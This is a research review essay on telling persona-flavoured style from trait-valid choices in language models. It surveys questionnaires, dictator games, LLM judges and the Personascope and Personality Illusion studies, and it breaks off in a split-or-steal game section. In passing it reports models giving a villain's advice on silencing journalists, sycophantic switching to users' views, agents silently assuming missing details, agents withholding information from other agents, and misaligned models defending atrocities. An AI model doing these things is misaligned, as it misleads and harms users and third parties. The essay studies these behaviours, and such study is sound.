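# Persona-flavoured performance versus trait-valid behaviour in language-model tasks

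## Two kinds of task for a model with a persona

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take on many different characters. Its persona is the character it speaks as, with the traits, attitudes and values that people attribute to that character. Companies give their assistants a friendly or careful persona, and social scientists who simulate groups of people with language models give each simulated person a different one. Both will want to know whether the persona affects the model's choices as well as its manner of speaking. A model can sound generous, cautious or agreeable without making choices that match, and some tests measure only how it sounds.

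Suppose a developer opens a model's instructions with the words "You are a generous colleague" and then gives it two tasks. In task (a), the model describes its attitude to sharing. In task (b), the model has a budget of 100 web searches to finish its own research assignment. A second agent asks for some of them, and the model decides how many to hand over.

The answer to (a) will almost certainly be warm. This shows that the instruction has had an effect and that the model can reproduce the way generous people talk. It doesn't show how the model would divide anything, because the model gives up no more by answering warmly than by answering coldly. The answer to (b) shows how much the model gives away when every search it gives away makes its own assignment harder. A single split doesn't show the reason for it, though. The model may have followed the word "generous" as it would an instruction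 to use bullet points. It may split things evenly whatever its persona. Or it may have planned badly, giving searches away because it misjudged how many its assignment needs. To separate these explanations, the developer has to know how much the same model gives without the persona, with a differently worded one, and when the searches matter more or less.

Persona-flavoured performance, such as the answer to (a), is output that matches a persona in tone, vocabulary or stated attitude, regardless of what the model would choose. Trait-valid behaviour consists of choices that vary with the trait and are not better explained by style, obedience to wording, or ability. Task (b) can produce evidence of trait-valid behaviour, though one run is far from proof.

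### Traits, self-reports and behavioural tasks

Persona induction is any method of giving a model a persona. The easiest is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, sometimes with a few examples of the character speaking. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) describes two more: fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected text, and steering, which shifts the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with the persona.

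A trait is a tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, so a single generous split is not a trait. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied this requirement to 318 features computed from recorded runs of 80 models. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, if it distinguished between models, and if models that scored high on it in one task tended to score high in others. Seventy-nine features passed, and a factor analysis grouped them into six dimensions. Four of these (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist) come from word use, so they describe real properties of a model, but only of how it talks. The other two, planful and deliberate, come from the steps the agents took.

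Psychologists commonly describe human personality along five dimensions, the Big Five. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), which simulates agents defined by these traits, describes openness as readiness for new experiences, conscientiousness as organisation and self-discipline, extraversion as sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness as cooperativeness and compassion, and neuroticism as a tendency towards negative emotions. Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire on which people rate statements about themselves on a Likert scale, a row of numbers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.

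A self-report is a model's rating or description of its own traits, usually on such a questionnaire. In people, self-reports predict single behaviours poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours that rarely exceed 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives a range of roughly 0 to 0.20 for self-reports and behavioural measures of the same thing. So if a model's questionnaire answers fail to predict one particular choice, that alone is not unusual by human standards.

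A behavioural task scores what the model picks or does, not how it describes itself. When the response is free text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts models in 11 short situations. In each, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as points to allocate, then explains it in about 50 words. The judge, GPT-5.4, uses both the number and the explanation to assign a trait score from 1 to 5. On 200 responses that four people also rated, the judge exactly matched the median human score in 64% of cases and came within one level of it in 98.5%.

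That is good agreement about how to apply a rubric, but whether the rubric captures the trait is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Yang and colleagues checked this on people, and kept a situation only if participants' scores in it rose with their questionnaire ratings on the matching trait. The correlations for the situations they kept range from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These are respectable for personality research but probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers rewrote or replaced the situations that failed over three rounds of testing. The correlations also come from people, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the same situations measure the same traits in a language model. In addition, the judge reads the model's explanation as well as its number, so the model's choice of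 words can affect a score meant to measure its decision.

### From questionnaire to consequential action

Describing an attitude is near one end of a range of tasks, and giving up searches is near the other. Using generosity as the trait, we can compare tasks along this range by what the model would have to give up to answer in character.

**Questionnaire.** *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) had 24 models rate 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65. The model gives up nothing by choosing a high rating, since a 7 is as easy to produce as a 2. Three of the statements were reverse-worded, which catches a model that agrees with everything, but a model that knows what altruism means will get those right too.

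**Essay in character.** The generous model writes a page on what it would do with a lottery win, and readers or an LLM judge rate how generous the writer seems. Han and colleagues note from earlier work that people can often recognise the intended persona from a model's writing. The model again gives up nothing by writing that it would donate the whole jackpot.

**Hypothetical dilemma.** Andric also gave the models 17 choices between a self-regarding and an other-regarding option, such as spending a free Saturday resting or helping a neighbour move. In a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model chose the balanced one every time. Without that option, the models chose the other-regarding one in 65.6% of cases on average, from 48% for the lowest model to 85% for the highest. The models could no longer hedge, but they gave up nothing else, because the dilemmas were hypothetical. The prompts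 also had the model advising a friend rather than choosing for itself, which Andric lists among the study's limitations.

Andric compares the 65.6% with the questionnaire average, which rescales to 77.5%, and concludes that models overrate their own altruism. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because a position on a seven-point scale and a share of choices are different quantities.

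A dilemma can be informative even if the model gives up nothing by its choice, provided researchers pair the dilemma with a general statement. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave them a scenario in which they controlled a car that could swerve into one person, or two, to spare five pedestrians. Across 23 such general questions on morality, risk, fairness and similar matters, small changes in the concrete case often moved the model away from the principle it had endorsed. This result shows inconsistency, but it is little evidence of what a model would give up to be consistent.

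The standard example of a game with stated points is the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum and decides alone how much to give to another. The recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, which is why *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), however, notes that people may give out of altruism, to follow a norm of fairness, or to protect their self-image.

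The closest measurement to the generosity contrast comes from this game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 monetary units to divide and varied a single persona word in the prompt. They also ran a neutral prompt with no persona.

| Persona in the prompt | Average share given away |
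|---|---|
| Generous | 49.1% |
| None | 46.4% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

The persona word does change the allocation, but nearly all of the change comes from the selfish persona. The generous persona adds 2.7 percentage points to what the model gives without a persona, which is already well above the human average of about 28%. Someone who saw only the generous condition would credit the persona with the almost even split, though the model makes nearly the same split without one. The wording around the persona matters too, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight variations in the prompt significantly affect what models decide in this game. When the model gives, it keeps fewer of the units that the prompt says belong to it, but those units can't be spent on anything, and the exchange ends once the model has stated its allocation.

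In an **agent task whose outcome changes**, a model acts over many steps, calling tools or sending messages, and its early choices alter what is possible later. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) sets up agents as altruistic or selfish, has them draw on a common resource, and measures how long the group survives. An agent that shows restraint harvests less now. When the resource was scarce, however, groups built on several of the models collapsed early whether they had started out altruistic or selfish, which the researchers attributed to an inability to adapt. Survival time in that setting measures ability at least as much as altruism.

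A task with real consequences also may not require the agent to give anything up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that hold information other agents need for their tasks. The sender loses nothing by sharing it, and the instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's revenue, yet some agents still withhold or delay. An agent that does share under these conditions is following instructions at no loss to itself, which is weak evidence of generosity. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) makes the necessary distinction by classifying each action by its effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's. An action that helps the group and leaves the agent no worse off is costless altruism, and one that helps the group at the agent's expense is altruistic sacrifice.

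The value of task (b) depends on the same distinction. If the assignment takes 30 searches, a model with 100 can give away 40 and lose nothing. If it takes 90, giving away 40 will probably make the model fail the assignment. Only the second case is a costly choice, meaning one where choosing the option that fits the trait requires giving up something the task otherwise rewards. A researcher can also vary the number of searches required to look for the indifference price, the size of the sacrifice at which the model picks the generous option half the time.

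### What researchers call the mismatch, and who should care

"Persona-flavoured" and "trait-valid" are descriptive labels. Han and colleagues call the mismatch between a model's self-description and its choices a "personality illusion", Yang and colleagues call it a "knowledge-decision gap", and others write of a dissociation between self-report and behaviour. These terms all refer to a comparison of two sets of scores, which is narrower than trait validity. Yang and colleagues compute their gap as the average squared difference between a model's self-reported and decision scores on the Big Five. Of their 14 models, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small one, had the smallest gap, but both sets of its scores lay near the midpoint of the scale, so it was consistent mainly in having no pronounced traits. A larger model could also close the gap by following the persona's wording in both the questionnaire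 and the decision.

A game studio that wants a kindly innkeeper only needs kindly dialogue, so persona-flavoured performance is enough. The difference between performance and trait-valid behaviour matters when someone uses the declared character to predict what the model will do. A firm might tell a purchasing agent to be cautious, ask it how it handles risk, and give it a company account because it answers carefully. But persona prompts tend to change self-reports more than choices. Kocielnik and colleagues also point out that a deployed model's stated disposition and its later behaviour rarely share a context window, the text the model can draw on at one time. When the agent makes a purchase, it usually no longer has its earlier answer in context to stay consistent with.

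Models without an assigned persona raise the same problem. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks and recorded how the models worked along 23 dimensions, such as whether they ask questions first or state their assumptions. The models' own reports of how they typically behave matched their most common behaviour on about half of the dimensions. One of the habits studied is filling in missing information without telling the user. In the paper's example, a traveller who depends on public transport books a room based on an agent's itinerary, then discovers that the itinerary assumes a car.

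## How a model can pass a trait task by style alone

A task can present a situation, require a decision and produce a score without testing what a model would choose. If the model can detect which trait is being tested, it may get full marks by writing in a style that suggests the trait. This can happen in at least five ways, and a single task may allow several of them. The example items below are invented.

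The most obvious case is an item that names the trait. If a model's system prompt contains the word "generous", the model can pass the item "I am generous with my time", rated from 1 to 5, just by matching the word and answering 5. Rewording the item as "I like to share what I have" makes little difference, because any competent language model can connect sharing with generosity.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared eight open models' questionnaire ratings with the replies those models were likely to give to real users. They used 104 queries that people had put to chatbots, forums or an advice column, each paired with prewritten replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close such replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if those ratings correlated with the raters' scores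 on that trait. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to give each reply.

Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's Big Five traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77. Rankings based on reply probabilities averaged a correlation of only 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter one. Because each correlation compares rankings of just five traits, the figures for single models vary widely, from −0.80 to 0.90, but the averages are far apart. The models also gave similar ratings to questionnaire items about the same trait, whereas their reply probabilities varied almost as widely across items about the same trait as across items about different ones.

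Song and colleagues attribute the tidy questionnaire profiles to cues in the wording, which let a model infer what an item measures. They found a similar pattern with personas. Telling a model that it was elderly or right-wing moved its questionnaire ratings towards those of real people in that group, but the reply probabilities shifted inconsistently across models. The comparison is imperfect because a reply's probability depends on its phrasing as well as on the trait it expresses. Even a close match would not have tested the model's choices, because a likely reply is still only text.

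An item that never names the trait can still reveal the expected answer if one option is plainly in character. Suppose a colleague is struggling with a report, and the model can either (A) gladly set aside an hour to help her or (B) tell her that the report isn't its problem. A model playing a generous persona will pick A, but so will a model with no persona, because B is rude. A model playing a miser will know to pick B. The item tests whether the model can work out what the character would do. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a choice has to be recognisably connected with generosity to measure it, but it becomes a problem when the model only has to recognise the right option.

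The weak point in scoring free-text answers is often a rubric that counts trait words. Suppose the generous model is asked what it would do with an unexpected bonus, and a judge scores the generosity of its answer from 0 to 4. "I'd love to spread the joy! Sharing is what makes money worth having" will score very well, although it mentions no amount or recipient. "Half to my sister, she's behind on the rent" commits the speaker to more but contains fewer of the words the rubric counts.

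A model can pass by style even when the task asks for a number, if the judge reads the model's explanation along with its choice. Suppose a model with a cautious persona has £1,000 to divide between a savings account and one volatile share. It puts £800 into the share and explains that, having weighed the downside carefully, it is keeping a prudent reserve. A judge may well give this a respectable score for caution, and give a lower score to the same £800 with the comment "fortune favours the bold". The allocation is identical, so any difference between the two scores comes from the wording. The judge in ActTraitBench also sees both the choice and the explanation, so it is open to the same effect.

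Finally, a model can pass without relying on its vocabulary when the right answer requires no trade-off. Suppose a user asks an agreeable agent to rename a file from "final_notes" to "notes_final", and the agent does it. This is a real action that a researcher can score without a judge. But a disagreeable agent would rename the file too, perhaps while complaining, so the action isn't evidence of the trait. The item would be informative only if the user's request conflicted with something else the agent is supposed to protect, such as a script that only works with the old file name.

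### Trait rubrics in practice

Counting trait markers makes sense when the trait is a manner of speaking. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) define a trait as an attribute of an assistant's communication style. In one experiment, they make Llama-3.1-8B more playful by training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and adjusting the reward according to how far each answer's activations lean in a "playful" direction. They also vary the strength of the adjustment.

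The evaluation uses 100 light prompts, such as whether to get a cat or a dog. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, compares five answers from the adjusted model with five from the same model trained without the adjustment, and picks one of five strength levels from "none" (0) to "dramatic" (4). The rubric defines strength as the "saturation density" of trait markers and suggests counting the trait-coded choices in each paragraph, including vocabulary, punctuation and ornament.

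Playfulness scores rose steadily with the strength of the adjustment, which the researchers controlled, so the rubric measures well whether and how much training has changed a model's register. Meanwhile, the model's average score over 17 reasoning tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and by 10.7 at the strongest. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a model pushed too far can still rate high for playfulness, because the playful register persists in output that has otherwise broken down. They therefore have the judge record separately whether the answers are coherent, and advise reading the two results together.

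The rubric has a blank for the name of the trait, which Bhalla and colleagues filled with "playful" or "poetic". If someone wrote "generous" there, the judge would still return a score, but it would reflect how often the answers used warm and giving phrases, regardless of whether the model ever gave anything away. Some traits in the same paper already have this problem. In another experiment, they train a model to be overconfident, which they describe as making sweeping, definitive claims without uncertainty. A model could write like that and still run every check before it deletes a file, or hedge every sentence and skip the checks.

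In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a broader instruction, to focus only on whether the model exhibits a given trait. To find activation directions for 240 traits, they generated five pairs of system prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair commanding the trait and the other its opposite, and collected the model's answers to a long list of questions. The judge scored the trait in each answer from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present). They kept a trait only if enough of the pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart.

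That instruction doesn't tell the judge to count markers, and the judge may give credit for content, such as a specific offer to share. Lu and colleagues also avoided questions that ask for the trait outright. For example, they asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic model and a diplomatic one should answer differently. But the system prompt still tells the model to show the trait, and the answer is an opinion that doesn't commit the model to any action. A difference of 50 points shows that the system prompt changed the text, which the researchers needed to know before they could compute a direction from the activations. The score serves that purpose well, but it doesn't show whether the same prompt would change a decision.

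Their rubric for roles, as opposed to traits, gives more weight to the identity a model claims than to how it behaves. A model scores 2 if it calls itself an AI but has some attributes of the role, such as an altruistic AI for the role "altruist". It scores 3 if it plays the role fully, for instance by giving itself another name. A model would therefore score higher by posing as a philanthropist and giving nothing than by giving away everything it had while calling itself an AI.

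### Personascope: the same villain induced four ways

Identity and conduct need separate scores. Berczi, Kim and colleagues provide them in Personascope, a test suite released in June 2026 as work in progress. Each of its 30 items has a prompt or short series of prompts and a rubric. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, sorts every response into a category, and an item's score is the share of runs in the category of interest. Selected items contribute to two overall scores between 0 and 1.

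The identity score, called persona-adoption depth, measures whether the model introduces itself as the character and stays in the role when asked to step out of it. The second score, value drift, measures how far the persona changes the model's answers to value-laden prompts. Five of its six components concern safety refusals and misaligned opinions. The sixth concerns claims to knowledge the character couldn't have, such as a fictional wizard's claim to know how to program in Python.

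The main experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, with Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie as personas. The researchers compared four ways to induce a persona: biographical examples in the prompt, a system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and gated fine-tuning, which ties the persona to a tag in the prompt. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so they could compare all four methods only on that model.

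The clearest result comes from comparing four versions of GPT-4.1 as Voldemort. All four introduce themselves as Voldemort or as Tom Riddle, the character's original name, but their answers differ when someone asks how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity score | Value drift | Example reply to the question about journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refuses, in the ordinary assistant's voice |
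| Gated fine-tuning, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggests legal and institutional pressure |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggests personal leverage |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Gives advice in the villain's voice |

The replies are single examples, while the scores come from 32 samples per version. If the test included only "Who are you?", all four versions would count as the same persona. The full identity score is more informative because it includes questions that press the model to drop the persona. In this table, the versions that stay in character most firmly also drift furthest.

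That relationship does not hold for every persona. Curie reached deep adoption with almost no drift. So did Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt brings out in GPT-4o and that has a distinctive voice. Spiral had an identity score of 0.81, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests and kept to well-aligned opinions. In their tests, Berczi and colleagues found no case of the reverse, where a model's values shifted strongly without the model taking on the identity.

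Curie's result needs careful interpretation, though, because value drift mostly measures movement towards harm. A persona that made a model far more generous or cautious would also score near zero. We can therefore use Personascope to test whether a model given a villain's name also adopts the villain's values, but it offers only an analogy for generosity or caution.

### Leading and open questions

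Several of Personascope's early findings did not hold when Berczi and colleagues reworded their questions. A leading question hints at its answer, so a model can go along with it, just as it can when rating a statement that names its trait. For example, the invented question "How did a wizard of your power master Python?" contains both the character and the claim that it has mastered Python. In their open version, the researchers ask whether there are any limits on what the model actually knows about Python.

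They report how much three measurements changed:

| What they measured | Leading wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Subordinate-aide" answers after gated fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort justifying claims in character | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Gated models acknowledging that they are playing a persona | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The "subordinate-aide" effect disappeared, so the leading question seems to have caused it. In-character justification fell by about two-fifths but remained common, which suggests that the persona contributes to it. The leading wording also inflated acknowledgement of the persona (last row), even though that is an out-of-character answer. Leading questions apparently push a model towards whatever they suggest, whether or not it fits the persona.

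Berczi and colleagues now use the open versions for all their headline scores. However, their confidence intervals cover only variation across the sampled prompts, not differences between repeated fine-tuning runs or between alternative phrasings, which these three rows show can matter a great deal. Most configurations also have only eight samples per probe.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. GPT-4.1 judged its own answers in much of the study, so the researchers rescored the four Voldemort versions with Claude Haiku 4.5. The identity scores moved by no more than 0.01, and the largest change in drift was from 0.64 to 0.58, for the system prompt. This check is reassuring, but it covers only one character on one model.

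### When a prompt does change the answers

A prompted persona can change the content of a model's answers as well as their voice. A refusal and harmful advice differ in content, whatever their tone. On GPT-4.1, a system prompt of about two sentences produced more value drift than fine-tuning did, and Llama-3.3-70B also showed both a deep identity and high drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the same prompt, with an identity score of 0.35 against Llama's 0.96. It seldom refused the identity questions and mostly kept answering as the assistant. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and Berczi and colleagues limit their claim to permissive models, which readily take on a persona.

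Berczi and colleagues also tried other wordings of the prompt on GPT-4.1. The original prompt and three paraphrases all told the model to role-play or answer as the character, and drift ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", the identity score stayed high at 0.85, but drift fell to 0.18. They conclude that telling the model to answer in character brings the persona's values into its behaviour, and that giving it only the name does not.

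The model may simply have followed its instructions. An instruction to answer every question as Voldemort would covers the content of the answers, so giving a villain's advice complies with it. Following the wording of the instruction explains most of the difference between 0.18 and 0.64, which makes that difference weak evidence of trait-valid behaviour. The remaining 0.18 is more plausibly an effect of the persona itself, though it is small.

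One transcript is weak evidence that a persona's influence grows over a conversation. In it, a model given a system prompt to play Voldemort refuses a dangerous chemistry request at the third turn, then gives advice on suppressing the press at the ninth. But these are different requests, and GPT-4.1 under the villain prompt answered a question like the second one without any earlier turns.

In none of Personascope's items does the model lose points, budget or progress on a task by answering in character, so the scores don't show whether it would still do so if it had something to lose. Safety training does make the model avoid harmful advice by default, so giving such advice as a villain is stronger evidence of a trait than a warm tone would be.

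An easier test of commitment is to challenge the model after it has answered in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with historical figures, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They fine-tuned models to speak as people such as Charles Darwin, then tested claims the person would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. In one exchange, the model, speaking as Darwin, confidently states that claim. When the user objects that many experts disagree, it withdraws the claim, still in Darwin's voice, and says that physics is beyond its competence.

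The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. After ordinary persona fine-tuning, the activations for the character's false beliefs barely moved towards the "true" side. In models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, the activations did shift for some false claims, particularly ones defending historical atrocities. These models also stood by misaligned claims about half the time when challenged. Fine-tuning can therefore change more than a model's style, but training a model to speak as a character doesn't guarantee that it will.

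Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than anything like belief. The challenge test avoids that problem but has another, because chatbots often back down when a user disagrees. Deference can't be the whole explanation, since the model without misaligned training defended true claims more readily than false ones.

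## Experiments that compare what a persona says with what it chooses

To find out whether a model acts on what it says, researchers give it both a questionnaire and a behavioural task and compare the results. Challenging the model's answers shows only whether it stands by them. In some of these experiments a persona changes only the questionnaire answers, while in others it also changes the model's choices in the task. Differences in how the experiments were set up explain much of this disagreement.

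### Agreeable answers, unchanged choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues tested 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, ranging from an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and keep working towards a goal. It also completed tasks adapted from psychology experiments on people.

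The risk task was the Columbia Card Task, in which the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. For social bias, the model matched names typical of two groups, such as Black and White people, with words like "good" and "bad". The honesty task consisted of factual questions, half of which mentioned invented things. The model rated its confidence in each answer twice, so the researchers could compare the ratings with its accuracy and with each other. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposite opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy.

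Most of these tasks involve no trade-off. The moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model loses nothing whether it sides with the user or holds its position. The same is true when it chooses one word pairing over another, or states high confidence instead of low. Only the card game has a trade-off, because a player who stops early forgoes the points that further cards might have earned. Even there, caution isn't always a sacrifice, because a player who only wants a high score would also stop once the next card would lose points on average.

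Before adding trait personas, Han and colleagues checked whether questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. They ran each model 27 times per test, using three default system prompts, three temperatures (settings that control how random the word choice is) and three repeats of each combination. They then tested whether trait scores varied with behaviour across those runs. About 24% of the trait-task associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

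If questionnaire scores were unrelated to behaviour on the tasks, only about 5% of the associations should have been significant. The two do seem to vary together more often than that, but a higher agreeableness score doesn't predict which way the behaviour will move. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often. Counting all associations, significant or not, the match rate was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

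This test is hard to pass because all 27 runs come from the same model with nearly the same instructions. Psychologists correlate traits with behaviour across people who differ. If a model gives almost the same questionnaire answers on every run, there is very little variation to correlate with its behaviour, and Han and colleagues had found that instruction tuning makes those answers more consistent.

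Their persona experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait on purpose. They built an agreeable persona and a self-regulated one from lists of trait keywords, using three established ways of writing such prompts, and compared each with the default. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona was present. The coefficient, β, measures how strongly a score predicts the persona. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the persona is present by e^β.

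The agreeable persona multiplied the odds of self-reported agreeableness by about 52 (β = 3.95). Its effect on sycophancy, seen in how the models responded to a user's opinion, was well within chance, multiplying the odds by only 1.03 (β = 0.03, p = 0.67).

The result was slightly less clear than these two figures suggest. Across the three prompt wordings, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant in some cases. A coefficient of 0.32 means the odds rise by about 38%, so an agreeable persona may make models slightly more sycophantic with some wordings. The self-regulated persona had no detectable effect on the card game, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.20, although it raised self-reported self-regulation under every prompt (β of roughly 2.2 to 2.9).

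The self-regulated persona didn't produce a very coherent character on the questionnaire either. It raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, which makes sense, but it lowered agreeableness and openness. In the same models without the persona, both traits had risen along with self-regulation.

There are reasons to be cautious about the missing behavioural effects. Han and colleagues chose sycophancy and risk for the persona experiment because these tasks had shown the most counterintuitive patterns, so they tested personas where the link between trait and behaviour was already weak. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy is also debatable, since an agreeable person might not change their mind about a moral dilemma just because a stranger disagrees. The null result could therefore mean that the persona doesn't affect choices, or that this choice has little to do with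 agreeableness. Agreeing with the user had no downside for the model, so a deterrent can't explain the missing effect on sycophancy. Han and colleagues also left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for future research.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote *The Personality Illusion*, later argued that the Big Five may have been the wrong measure. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with single behaviours above 0.20, so a weak result in models might reflect the questionnaire more than the models. They replaced the Big Five questionnaire with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's intention to do something predicts whether they do it. That intention depends on their attitude to the behaviour, what they think others expect, and how much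 control they feel they have.

Intention questions specify the action and the situation. A Big Five item is about whether the model sees itself as cautious, while an intention item is about whether it intends to turn cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of question to 11 models and used the same four types of task. Each task came in two versions built around opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. In the shared-session design, the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, so the model's answers were still in its context when it chose. In the separate-session design, they were independent requests with the same temperature, system prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the random part of word choice), and the task request contained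 no record of the questionnaire. The researchers did not tell the model to act consistently in either design.

The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model. The last column gives this correlation after the researchers added character descriptions to the separate-session design.

| Task | Shared session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
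|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

In the shared session, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the human figure. On the same tasks, the best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait were significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and two of the three had effects in the wrong direction.

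Answers to specific questions predict behaviour much better than answers to broad ones, at least while the model can still see those answers. This only weakly supports personality testing, because asking a model how it intends to play this card game is close to asking what it is about to do, and a good answer predicts only one choice. A trait is supposed to cover many situations, and the Big Five questions, which are meant to measure such traits, predicted almost nothing.

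The social bias result should also be read more cautiously than Kocielnik and colleagues read it. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped pairings. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and they leave the task out of the 0.40 average, which falls to 0.25 when it is included. But the human studies they cite usually find a weak positive correlation of 0.15 to 0.25, whereas the models' correlation of −0.59 is much stronger and in the opposite direction. Someone who used the self-reports to choose a fair model would tend to pick a more biased one.

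### What survived separate sessions

When the questionnaire was removed from the conversation, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy and fell modestly for honesty, while the reversed correlation for bias remained. In the card game, the correlation was already weak, and its drop was too small to distinguish from noise.

To find out why, Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether each model gave the same self-reports and made the same choices in both designs. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the designs, but sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Qwen3-235B's pattern of sycophantic behaviour almost completely reversed when the questionnaire was removed (−0.96). Behaviour on the bias task was nearly identical in the two designs (0.98), and behaviour on the honesty task was moderately similar (0.45).

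The questionnaire had been influencing the sycophancy it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues observed that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it without being told to. Gu and colleagues had earlier warned that a model's stated preference can influence its later choices, and recommended starting a new chat for every question. The surviving correlations are better evidence of something stable in the model, such as habits from training that affect both what it reports and what it does.

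Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine ended near zero or below. Qwen3-235B, which had matched the human directions most often in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A high score in one conversation is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave in another.

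Kocielnik and colleagues then tested whether a fixed identity would restore the link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. They used 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic personas, and put the same description in both the questionnaire request and the task request. The personas made self-reports more consistent between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But they didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it, and they weakened it for honesty.

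A likely explanation is that the description gives the model the same material to answer from each time. A model playing a careful retired accountant can work out how such a person would fill in a questionnaire, and will reach much the same answer in every session. But the description doesn't cover how many cards to turn over, so the details of the game may affect that choice more than the character does. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons for such mismatches, but test neither. Safety training may separate what models say from what they do, or models may have less control over their behaviour than over their descriptions of it.

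This experiment tests trait personas only indirectly. The researchers chose characters with varied backgrounds and personalities, but didn't design them to be high or low in risk-taking or sycophancy. They also measured whether choices varied with self-reports, which is different from measuring whether the personas changed them. A character could have changed a model's behaviour in a way the questionnaire missed.

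### Games in which the persona changed the choice

Personas have had more visible effects in games where players either cooperate or take advantage of each other. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models 20 personas, each with a name, an age and a short backstory. The models played 15-round games against a "virtual human", which was GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt and no assigned strategy. In each round the players talked, then secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, each earned 3 points, and if both stole, each earned 1. If only one stole, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

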